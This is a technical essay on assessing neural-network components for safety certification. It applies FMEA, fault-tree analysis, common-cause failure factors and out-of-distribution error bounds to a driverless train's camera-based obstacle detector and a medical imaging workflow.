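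*The August Problem*, an essay in the newsletter The AI Monitor, takes the opposite view. It argues that FMEA and fault tree analysis work by enumerating failure modes, and that in conventional software the logic of the code limits how many there are. In an AI system, the failure modes include everything the training data did not cover, which is unknown by definition and may be unlimited. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the narrower argument that, in cars, functional safety analysis looks for malfunctions and was not designed for a component that works as built but performs too poorly for its task.

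Part of this dispute is about words. An FMEA separates failure modes from their causes, so a missed obstacle is one failure mode, and the sheeting, the low sun and the raindrop are causes. Salay and colleagues are right that the modes form a short list and that engineers can work out the consequences for the vehicle in the usual way, but the essay is also right that nobody can list the causes. Other researchers have built on Salay and colleagues' idea with "hazard contribution modes", which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as a classification of the ways a learned component's outputs can lead to hazardous states.

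An FMEA can still work when the list of causes is incomplete. Nobody can list every reason a speed sensor might read too low, but analysts accept this because field data from thousands of sensors give a failure rate that covers all the causes, including those nobody has identified. For a conventional program, they argue instead that the fault is absent. The obstacle detector needs either a failure rate that holds for unfamiliar pictures or an argument that the network will not miss the obstacles in them.

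Salay and colleagues' survey suggests how much harder the argument for absence becomes with a learned component. They found that about 40 per cent of the 34 techniques that the car standard lists for individual software units do not apply to such a component at all, because they concern source code. Others, such as a reviewer's walk-through of the program, would need adapting. They did not expect more training data to solve the problem at the higher integrity levels. They recommended using redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, or confining the network's choices to a fixed envelope of safe actions. *The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a template for the safety argument that has to connect a perception component with the vehicle around it.

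### A medical FMEA with scores

Some analysts have filled in the open columns by judgement. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, analysed a generic hospital workflow in which a network might outline organs or find tumours in a scan, and physicians then decide on treatment. They used a method that a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine wrote for radiotherapy. It scores each cause from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, and multiplies the three into a risk priority number. For a faulty output from the network, the scores were:

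| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The 240 is twice the next highest number in their analysis, and their reasoning was cautious. They knew nothing about the model's robustness, so they assumed it was unreliable. They chose the 8 because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment, and the 10 because they judged that the error would probably go unnoticed. They warn that the scores are subjective and should not be reused for a real system, and they question whether multiplying the three numbers makes sense.

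They had an experiment to support their distrust of the model. They trained a network to outline the liver, using scans of 131 patients, and it did well on test images, with an overlap score of 0.857 where 1 would be perfect. Then they altered a test image slightly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓC)

Here x is the original image, C is the network's error on it, and the gradient ∇ₓC gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the error. With a small ε, a person can hardly see the difference between the two images, and a radiologist would put them in the same class, but the network's outline of the liver was clearly worse on the changed image. The network's good test score had not revealed this weakness.

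The row for improper input is closer to the polytunnel problem, but its score of 30 looks too low for the train. Mercolli and colleagues were considering data outside the model's range of validity, and they expected staff to recognise the faulty result more or less easily. That is reasonable if the software is given the wrong type of scan. When an unfamiliar picture produces an ordinary-looking "clear", the detectability score should be 10 and the severity at least 8. If the occurrence score stays at 2, which is still a guess, the overall score rises from 30 to at least 160.

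The scale is also too coarse for SIL 4. Its lowest occurrence score, 1, covers every frequency below 0.01 per cent, or 10⁻⁴. If each obstacle on the line counts as one demand, 10⁻⁴ is the upper limit for SIL 4 in low-demand mode, so the entire SIL 4 range falls within a score of 1. The analysts gave the model a 3, which is outside that range.

This need not rule out the network in the hospital. A fault tree for the same workflow has an AND gate, because the network causes the patient to receive a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong and the physicians miss the error. Mercolli and colleagues would therefore lower the detectability score on a second pass. If it fell from 10 to 2, the risk priority number would fall from 240 to 48. Their FMEA can accommodate a network of any quality if something else catches its errors. On a driverless train, nobody checks the pictures, so the designers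 would have to find another way to catch errors.

### Analysing the training process instead

Most of the recent templates move the FMEA from the network to the process that produces it. Process FMEA comes from manufacturing, where a team goes through each production step and asks how it could go wrong. TR 5469 recommends applying one to a network's training, to find sources of bias and limitation before deployment. It covers this in two short paragraphs, with no worked table. It also mentions a variant called classification FMEA, for networks that sort their inputs into categories.

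The same report describes fault models, which are simplified descriptions of what can go wrong in each element of a system. For machine learning, the elements include the data sets, the model and the learning process. If analysts apply a fault model to every element, they can say that the analysis is complete, but only at the fault model's level of abstraction. "Training data incomplete" may be a complete description at that level, but it does not identify which picture is missing.

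Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, supplied the detail that TR 5469 lacks. Their template divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and pairs possible failures with known remedies. Applied to the obstacle detector, with invented examples in the last column, some of its rows would look like this:

| Step | What can go wrong | Remedy | On the railway |
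|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request is incomplete | Consult people who know the operation | Drivers mention debris after storms |
| Validate data | Dirt on a lens distorts the pictures | Compare with recorded baselines | Cameras checked against clean reference images |
| Preprocess data | Labels are wrong | Clean the labels | A second annotator finds a hidden tree marked as clear track |
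| Validate model | Test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent set | Test pictures come from separate journeys |
| Deploy model | The model learns wrongly in service | Turn off learning in service | The network stays fixed between approved releases |

Checking the data split and the labels is worthwhile. At ten pictures a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a team that puts one in the training set and the other in the test set will get a misleadingly high test score. Wrong labels matter even more, because training teaches the network to reproduce them. If an annotator marks a person in the shadow of a bridge as clear track, reducing the training error on that picture makes the network more dangerous.

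Schmitt and colleagues left a demonstration of the method to future work. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a stage for defining the problem and its system-level hazards, and another for constructing the correct answers the network learns from. It also sets new criteria for scoring severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. These changes improve the analysis of how developers build a network.

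*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a broader "AI-FMEA", which also covers failures of tools, organisations and the operating environment, and matches them with observable signals and controls. It lists covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, among the problems with training data. This row helps because it makes the team plan for unfamiliar inputs. But, much like the row for "any other picture", it only names a category. The team still doesn't know which inputs belong to it or how the network will respond to them.

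If the process FMEA succeeds completely, the drivers mention the storms, the developers add pictures of plastic sheeting, every label is correct and the test set is independent. The network may well learn to recognise sheeting, but the next unfamiliar object will be something else. The new pictures can also change how the network responds to objects it already handled well because, as TR 5469 points out, developers cannot separate the effect of data added to address one risk from the effects of the rest. They therefore have to test everything again.

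Even a faultless process does not determine what the trained function does. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce different networks from the same training set, because the search for good parameters may end at different values. Two such networks might agree on all million training pictures but disagree about the tree under the sheeting, and nothing in the process would show which is right. A bolt factory has less of this problem because its engineers know how furnace temperature affects hardness, and an inspector can measure a finished bolt against the drawing.

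IEC 61508 accepts evidence about the development process in place of a failure rate for software. For conventional programs, that process produces a specification, readable code and tests tied to both, so an assessor can check whether the work achieved its purpose. A completed ML FMEA shows that the developers asked sensible questions about their data and acted on the answers. The assessor would still need evidence about the trained network itself to fill in the row for missed obstacles, whether with a number or with an argument that the failure is absent.

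## Can a fault tree with learned components be given numbers?

A fault tree for the driverless train needs a basic event called "the network misses the obstacle", and analysts can calculate a result only if they give that event a probability. Safety engineers disagree about whether it has one. Braband and Schäbe argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that it does. They view machine learning as a form of curve fitting, like drawing a line through measured points, so they consider its errors statistical. They conclude that engineers should count these errors toward the limit on random dangerous failures, along with failures from worn relays and broken wires.

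Their example is a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by measuring one number for each. The numbers for left objects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the device calls an object "right" if its number is above a threshold z. The probability that it wrongly calls a left object "right" is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody knows m and σ exactly, so engineers estimate them from a sample and use pessimistic values. Each of these has a small probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, and the total charge is α + 2γ. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of that to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

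Braband and Schäbe leave the SIL 4 calculation to the reader. The limit is 10⁻⁴, so the same split gives α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Even if m and σ are known exactly, the threshold has to move from 2.0 to about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Only one left object in 40,000 lies that far out, and a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. The result therefore depends on the distribution staying normal beyond the data. They call the example academic because they assumed the true model, which engineers in practice would have to justify. Nobody has such a model for a camera image made up of six million numbers.

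The opposing view is that a fixed network's error is systematic, like a software fault, and so has no rate. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) interpret the current functional safety standards as ruling out any design with an explicit probability of failing to meet its safety requirements.

### How a fixed network can have a failure rate

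Both sides can be right, because the network is deterministic but the obstacles arrive at random. Let e(x) be 1 if the network misses the obstacle in picture x and 0 if it finds it. For any one picture, e(x) never changes. If D(x) is the probability that the next obstacle picture is x, the network's miss probability is

p = Σ D(x) e(x)

If obstacles appear λ times per hour and the network misses a fraction p of them, it misses obstacles at a rate of λp per hour. If a train meets two obstacles a day and its network misses 4 per cent of them, the network misses one about every 300 hours. The turbine trip with the mistyped limit had a failure rate in the same sense.

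This reconciliation works only if the analysts know the operational profile D and how the network performs on the unfamiliar part of it, and only if D does not change.

The rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Worn relays in different trains fail at different times, but trains that run the same neural network fail on the same kinds of input. If a storm scatters plastic sheeting over several lines, the network could fail on many trains in one morning.

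For ordinary obstacles, such as cattle and fallen trees, these assumptions may be reasonable, and Braband and Schäbe's approach then gives a usable number. But for a single camera and network, that number is far too high for the upper SILs. Designers therefore combine several channels, and the combined number depends on whether the channels miss the same obstacles.

### A fault tree for driverless freight trains

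Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, completed such a calculation for unstaffed freight trains running on ordinary open lines at up to 120 km/h. Their top event is that the detector reports no obstacle when one is present. They set the target at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

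The detector is built from modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without any learning. Each has its own camera, processor and power supply. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both report one at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance, and if the channels disagree for long, it raises an error. In simplified form, the fault tree for one module is:

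- Module reports clear track although an obstacle is present (OR)
  - Voter mishandles a disagreement (AND): the channels disagree; the voter has a passing hardware fault
  - Both channels fail together (OR): both cameras deliver bad pictures unnoticed; both recognition programs miss the obstacle

The paper assumes that developers build all the hardware and software to SIL 4, so the only design faults left are the misses that remain in the network after training. It calls these misses systematic but still gives them a probability.

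To put numbers on the tree, they modelled one processing cycle as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which a system jumps between states at given rates and its next state depends only on its present one. Each channel senses, interprets and transmits, and then the voter decides. When a channel interprets a picture with an obstacle in it, it moves to "obstacle" with probability 1 − p and to "no obstacle" with probability p. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the top event. The two channels' miss probabilities remain symbols, so engineers can insert better values later.

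For their main result, they used 0.04 for each channel. Published error rates suggested at the time that neither kind of channel would get below 0.02. Sensor and voter faults turned out to matter very little, so the probability that a module misses an obstacle is almost exactly the product of the two:

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

They also assumed that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that spoil the pictures, twice a day, or 2/24 times per hour. A single module would then fail at a rate of 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times the target. The paper incorrectly gives this rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵. A later report from the same group, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), gives the correct figure. The error does not affect the final result, which is calculated from 0.0016 rather than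 from this rate.

The complete detector has three modules, with different training and different recognition software, and the train brakes as soon as they are not unanimous. An obstacle goes unreported only if all three modules miss it:

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times lower than the target and below the SIL 4 range. Two modules would narrowly miss the target, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that a camera-only detector of this kind could already be certified for slow freight trains.

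The result is essentially 0.04⁶, so doubling every channel's miss rate makes it 64 times worse. Provided that the six channels fail independently, the detector would still meet the freight target if each missed one obstacle in ten, since 2/24 × 0.1⁶ is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸.

### Searching for undiscovered kinds of obstacle

A measured miss rate of 4 per cent could leave out whole kinds of obstacle that the network never recognises. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for these, based on the coupon collector's problem of how many cards a collector must buy to complete a set. For 100 equally common cards, the average is about 519, because the last few take so long to turn up.

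The engineers first take the pictures that the network labels as obstacles and divide them into classes. Two pictures are in the same class if one could turn gradually into the other without changing the network's output. A picture of a cow and a picture of a lorry may both be labelled as obstacles but belong to different classes, because every gradual change from one to the other passes through pictures that the network labels as clear.

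They then draw pictures at random from a large database of obstacles until every class has appeared at least once. If the classes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₙx))] dx

Rare classes account for most of this number, since a class with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 draws on average to appear. Next, the engineers suppose there is one more class, with probability pᵤ, of obstacles that the network classifies as clear track. They calculate how many pictures they would need to be almost sure of seeing it, and test that many. If it does not appear, they conclude that it does not exist or has a probability below pᵤ.

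Peleska and colleagues worked through a version of this test with invented data, because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed at the time. They used five batches of 90,000 pictures. An undiscovered class with a probability of 10⁻⁴ would have appeared in every batch, but a class with a probability of 10⁻⁵ could be absent from a batch. They concluded that any class they had overlooked had a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵, which they considered acceptable.

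It is acceptable only if other channels detect the obstacles in the overlooked class. If every test picture shows an obstacle and all six channels miss this class, the hazard rate is up to 2/24 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about eight times the freight target and 83 times the SIL 4 ceiling.

The larger difficulty is that the test takes its pictures from a database and not from the railway. If the database has no picture of sheeting wrapped around a tree, the test can never include one, however many pictures the engineers use. Peleska and colleagues expect that developers will have to add altered and synthetic pictures to real collections. These pictures can show a cow in fog or a car on a different crossing, but developers can add the sheeting only if somebody thinks of it.

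### Checking that the channels are independent

Gleirscher and colleagues base hardware independence on physical separation. They recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can spoil both cameras' pictures at once, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its pictures are useless, which stops the train. The remaining danger is that the two recognition programs evaluate pictures in a similar way.

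Their test for this uses an algorithm that finds which pixels were essential to a channel's output. Both channels process the same pictures, and a chi-squared test, a standard check for association, shows whether their sets of essential pixels are related. If the sets are related, the developers retrain the network or change its layout. If not, the authors conclude that the channels' misses are independent too, and they multiply the probabilities.

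Two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle, so that conclusion does not follow. One might look for the outline of a tree and the other for the texture of bark, and the sheeting hides both. The test can also wrongly suggest that two channels will fail together, because two good detectors looking at a cow should both rely on the pixels that show it.

A more direct check is to count how many obstacles both channels miss. If two independent channels each miss 4 per cent of obstacles, they should miss the same obstacle about 1,600 times in a million. This check is also limited to the obstacles in the database, and it can't detect the small overlap that is enough to invalidate the result.

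### The effect of a few shared misses

The common cause factor β from the turbine trip's calculation applies to the freight detector too. If a fraction β of each channel's misses are obstacles that all six channels miss, the hazard rate is approximately

2/24 × (0.04⁶ + β × 0.04)

| Misses shared by all six channels | Hazard rate per hour | Mean time between unreported obstacles, one train | Range |
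|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 330,000 years | Beyond SIL 4 |
| 1 in a million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 31,000 years | SIL 4 |
| 10 in a million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,400 years | SIL 3 |
| 100 in a million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 340 years | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 34 years | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 years | None |

If the channels share 1 per cent of their misses, the rate is about 3,300 times the SIL 4 ceiling and 330 times the freight target. To stay below the SIL 4 ceiling, they can share only about 3 misses in a million. A channel that misses 4 per cent of obstacles makes a million misses in 25 million obstacles, so engineers would need a collection of roughly that size to see three shared misses.

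The turbine trip tolerated a much higher β, keeping its SIL 4 rating up to 4.8 per cent, because each of its channels is far more reliable. One channel of the trip fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, while one camera channel misses an obstacle 3.3 × 10⁻³ times per hour, about 17,000 times as often. The freight detector gets nearly all of its safety from redundancy, so it loses most of that safety if its channels share even a small fraction of their failures. The machinery standard's checklist, which is for hardware, gives a β of 1 per cent for the best score.

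### Why several channels miss the same unfamiliar obstacle

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that programs written by separate teams to one specification would fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this by running 27 programs on a million random inputs. Students at two American universities had written the programs separately for the same missile-defence problem. Most were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed together on a few. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

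Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both their programs fail on a random input X is

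E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

The product in the freight calculation is the square of the average. The variance must be added to this, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

An unfamiliar obstacle is a hard input in this sense. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that each channel misses 90 per cent of the unfamiliar ones and 3.91 per cent of the rest. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 4 per cent. Nothing connects the channels, and for any given kind of obstacle they fail independently. The probability that all six miss an obstacle is nevertheless about

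0.001 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁴

which gives a hazard rate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 130,000 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues calculated from the same 4 per cent. If each channel caught half of the unfamiliar obstacles, the rate would still be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 13 times the freight target.

This would be hard to notice in tests on pairs of channels. If the database included the unfamiliar obstacles, two channels would both miss 0.23 per cent of obstacles, compared with 0.16 per cent if they failed independently. If the database left them out, both channels would miss 0.15 per cent, and they would look independent.

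*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found a similar pattern in neural networks by comparing, image by image, the errors of people and networks. Networks of different designs were remarkably consistent in their errors, while the overlap between networks and people was little more than chance would produce. Three networks of different designs may therefore offer much less protection than their separate miss rates suggest.

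Designers can reduce the overlap. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2022) that the more two networks' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods could in theory make joint failures even rarer than if the methods failed independently, provided the inputs hard for one method are easy for the other. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend three or more learned components that use different kinds of input, or that separate teams have built with different models and training data. They add the condition that the components work independently, but give no numerical criterion.

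Gleirscher and colleagues' design partly follows this advice by pairing each network with a conventional program. But all six channels use cameras, and the sheeting hides the tree from all of them. They suggest adding radar and laser scanners, which would help more because radar might detect the trunk through the plastic. This makes a low β more plausible but does not show that it is as low as 3 in a million, and the designers can argue only about obstacles they have thought of.

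### Railway rules and targets

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts this kind of redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, not against design faults, software faults or the results of imperfect training. They conclude that nobody could certify the detector under the existing European railway standards alone, and they turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows the failure model to include faults that remain after training.

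The restriction in EN 50129 has a sound technical basis, because running two recognition programs on separate computers does not prevent both from giving wrong results for the same unfamiliar image. Braband and Schäbe's approach can give one channel a failure rate, but treating its errors as random does not make them independent of the errors in other channels.

Obstacle detection may not need SIL 4. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that a 2023 risk analysis by Braband and others arrived at SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected automated driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The research project safe.trAIn, which worked on a driverless regional train, considers a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate.

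One argument for mild targets is that human drivers can do little to avoid hitting obstacles. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study of railway accidents which found that, even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions, because they seldom see the obstacle in time. Other analysts assume a human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which leads to stricter targets. Thomas and Conrad call the published analyses partly contradictory.

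With a 1 per cent target, shared misses matter far less. A single two-channel module with miss rates of 4 per cent would pass even if a fifth of the misses were shared:

0.2 × 0.04 + (0.8 × 0.04)² ≈ 0.9 per cent

Whether a detector that misses 1 per cent of dangerous obstacles is safe enough depends on how often trains meet them, which Thomas and Conrad list as an unsettled question. If a train meets two a day, the detector would miss one every 50 days on average. If a train meets one every ten years, it would miss one about every 1,000 years, which is roughly the freight target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

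Rarer obstacles would also relax the SIL 4 requirement. A function that has to act once in ten years is in low-demand mode, where SIL 4 means failing on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The six channels could then have up to one in 400 of their misses in common, instead of 3 in a million. That limit is still a quarter of the lowest β on the hardware checklist. The invented detector for which one obstacle in 1,000 is unfamiliar would fail on 5.3 demands in 10,000, so it would still not meet SIL 4.

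## Why is there no general error bound outside the training data?

Engineers could manage without a failure rate for unfamiliar inputs if they had an error bound, a proven limit on the network's error. A limit on the output itself is not enough. Many networks end in a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. If the train's obstacle detector ends in a sigmoid, it might output a score near 0 for clear track and near 1 for an obstacle. The formula guarantees a score between 0 and 1 for every picture, familiar or not, but the detector could still give a picture of an obstacle a score near 0.

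The correct score for the tree wrapped in plastic sheeting is 1. If the network outputs 0.01, the score is within the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1, but the train still hits the tree. The sigmoid guarantees only that the error is at most 1, which allows the network to be completely wrong. For a quantity with no upper limit, such as a distance, there isn't even this bound.

### What the examples leave open

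Training reduces the network's error on the examples. On other inputs, the output depends on the network's design and the training method, and many different functions fit the same examples equally well.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a deliberately simple example. A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. One function that fits the data reports the animal. Another reports the animal if the pixel is red and the opposite animal if it is yellow. Both score the same on any test set where the pixel is always red, but on photos with a yellow pixel the first is always right and the second always wrong. The training data do not rule out the second function, though nobody expects a real network to learn it. If a network avoids it, that is because the training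 method favours simpler functions, and a safety argument would have to rely on that bias.

### A braking distance that is 62 metres too short

To see how the error grows, suppose engineers train a network to calculate a train's braking distance from a single input, its speed v. The train slows at a = 1 m/s², so the correct answer is v²/2a. The training examples cover speeds up to 120 km/h.

The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are among the most common building blocks of neural networks. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network of ReLUs adds many such graphs together to form a chain of straight pieces. Training puts the bends where they help the chain follow the curve of the examples. Beyond the last bend, the graph continues in a straight line.

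At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), the braking distance is 33.3²/2 ≈ 556 m, and the curve rises by 33.3 m for each additional m/s. At 160 km/h, which is 11.1 m/s faster, the network gives 556 + 33.3 × 11.1 ≈ 926 m, but the correct distance is 44.4²/2 ≈ 988 m.

| Speed | Correct distance | Network's distance | Shortfall | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 556 m | 556 m | 0 | 0 |
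| 130 km/h | 652 m | 648 m | 4 m | 10 km/h |
| 140 km/h | 756 m | 741 m | 15 m | 20 km/h |
| 160 km/h | 988 m | 926 m | 62 m | 40 km/h |
| 200 km/h | 1,543 m | 1,296 m | 247 m | 80 km/h |

The last column assumes that the train starts braking at the distance the network gives. The error is always on the unsafe side, because the true curve bends upwards away from the line. The error cannot be detected from the output alone, since 926 m is plausible and continues smoothly from the figures at lower speeds. The network would also pass any test at speeds up to 120 km/h.

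This idealised example assumes that the network fits the training range exactly and that its last piece has the true slope at 120 km/h. A real network has a limited number of pieces. If its last piece joined the correct values at 110 and 120 km/h, the slope would be a little too low, and the network would give 910 m at 160 km/h, 77 m short.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear as soon as inputs leave the training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training and observed it in experiments with other depths and widths. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on the function x² between −3 and 3, each with a different type of unit. All three fitted the curve almost exactly in that range and departed from it immediately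 outside. The ReLU network continued in straight lines. The sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network, which uses a smoothed form of ReLU common in language models, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

Networks that are equally good on familiar inputs can therefore make different errors on unfamiliar ones. The sigmoid network's output is bounded, but its error keeps growing because x² does. Rocha and colleagues incorrectly describe the error as bounded.

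A ReLU network can still extrapolate correctly if the correct function is made of straight pieces and the training data show all its bends. Xu and colleagues proved that their networks learn a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction around the origin. When one input stayed constant throughout training, their networks often failed to do this. Engineers could apply this result to the braking network by giving it v² as its input instead of v, because braking distance is linear in v². But they would have to know the braking law already, in which case they wouldn't need a network. For recognizing obstacles from pixels, nobody knows a formula that engineers could use in this way.

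### High confidence far from the data

A classifier usually reports a confidence with its answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence often rises on unfamiliar inputs, so a drop in confidence cannot be relied on to identify them.

Such a classifier calculates a number for each class and converts these numbers into confidences. With two classes, the confidence is the sigmoid of the difference between the numbers, so a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent. Far from the training data, the network is linear, and the difference grows roughly in proportion to the distance. At ten times the distance, the difference is about 20, and the confidence falls short of 100 per cent by about 2 parts in a billion. Anyone who read this shortfall as a probability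 of error would think the classifier far better than SIL 4 requires, although its training data contained nothing like the input.

The theorem covers almost every direction in which an input can move away from the origin, if the network's linear formulas for two classes never rise at the same rate. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to camera images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues also developed a training method that lowers confidence on random noise, and found that it often helped with unrelated pictures too. But they showed this only by experiment, and the result gives no bound for pictures they did not test.

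Image networks can also fail in the opposite way. Rocha and colleagues discuss a finding by Kang and others that networks with many inputs tend towards a constant output as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best single answer for the training data as a whole. If 1 per cent of the obstacle detector's training pictures show an obstacle, its output for an unfamiliar picture will tend towards a 1 per cent chance of an obstacle, so the train will not brake.

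### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory provides error bounds only under certain conditions. The classical result, as Aaronson and colleagues state it, is that given enough examples, with high probability any function from a suitably limited class that fits them all will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The new inputs must come from the same distribution as the examples. The bound limits how often the function is wrong but does not identify the inputs on which it is wrong.

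In the conference talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) explains that without that condition, the error can be arbitrarily large if the inputs in service are concentrated where the training data are sparse.

An error bound can still hold if the inputs in service are distributed somewhat differently from those in training. Suppose no group of pictures is more than 100 times as common in service as in training. A network that is wrong on fewer than one in a million pictures from the training distribution will then be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 in service, even if all its errors are in the group that became more common. Aaronson and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the number of examples needed grows with the ratio of frequency in service to frequency in training. If a kind of picture occurs in service but never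 in training, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Aaronson and colleagues say this is true of most cases that matter in practice.

The best-known bound for a changed distribution comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Suppose the railway trains its detector on one line and wants to use it on another. Apart from a correction for the limited number of samples, the bound is

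error on new line ≤ error on old line + D + λ

The divergence D measures how much the pictures differ between the two lines. It is the largest difference between the lines in how often a pair of classifiers of the chosen type disagree. Engineers can estimate D without knowing which pictures show obstacles. The joint error λ (unrelated to the failure rate λ in the turbine calculation) is the lowest error, summed over the two lines, that any single classifier of that type could have.

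If the error on the old line is 1 per cent and D is 3 per cent, the error on the new line is at most 4 per cent plus λ. λ may be close to zero if one good rule works for both lines, but it may be 50 per cent if the right answers differ between them, which would make the bound useless. To find out, the railway needs correctly labelled pictures from the new line. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

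The bound is also very loose. They tested the theory on classifiers that judged whether product reviews were favourable. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and applied to clothing reviews, their estimate of the divergence was already well above one half, so the bound would guarantee nothing better than a coin toss. They did not intend these values as numerical estimates of the error, and the theory correctly predicted that classifiers trained on more distant sources would do worse.

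For SIL 4 in low-demand mode, the whole right-hand side of the bound would have to be below 10⁻⁴. The correction for limited samples makes this impractical even for the paper's simple classifier, which had 1,600 inputs. By the paper's formula, the correction falls below 10⁻⁴ only with about 170 trillion unlabelled examples from each domain. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would need more than 500,000 years to collect that many from one domain.

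### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved these results, but λ remains. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give algorithms that receive labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new. The algorithm either refuses, because the conditions have changed too much, or produces a function whose error on the new conditions is, with high probability, at most

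lowest possible error on the old conditions + λ + a small margin

The guarantee needs no assumption about what the new inputs look like, and it covers functions as complex as simple neural networks. Computing time stays manageable for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and inputs of limited size, but it grows much faster for deeper networks. The guarantee applies to the function the algorithm itself fits, so engineers cannot apply it to a network they have already trained in the usual way.

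Refusal suits a safety system, which could respond by stopping the train. However, the algorithm needs a whole sample of pictures from the new conditions before it can decide. The train meets the tree in plastic sheeting only once, with 8.6 seconds to spare at 80 km/h, so it cannot collect that sample first.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) uses a different training objective to remove the lowest possible error on the old conditions from a standard form of the bound. This leaves only a divergence, λ and a small margin. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that nobody can in general estimate it without labels from the new conditions.

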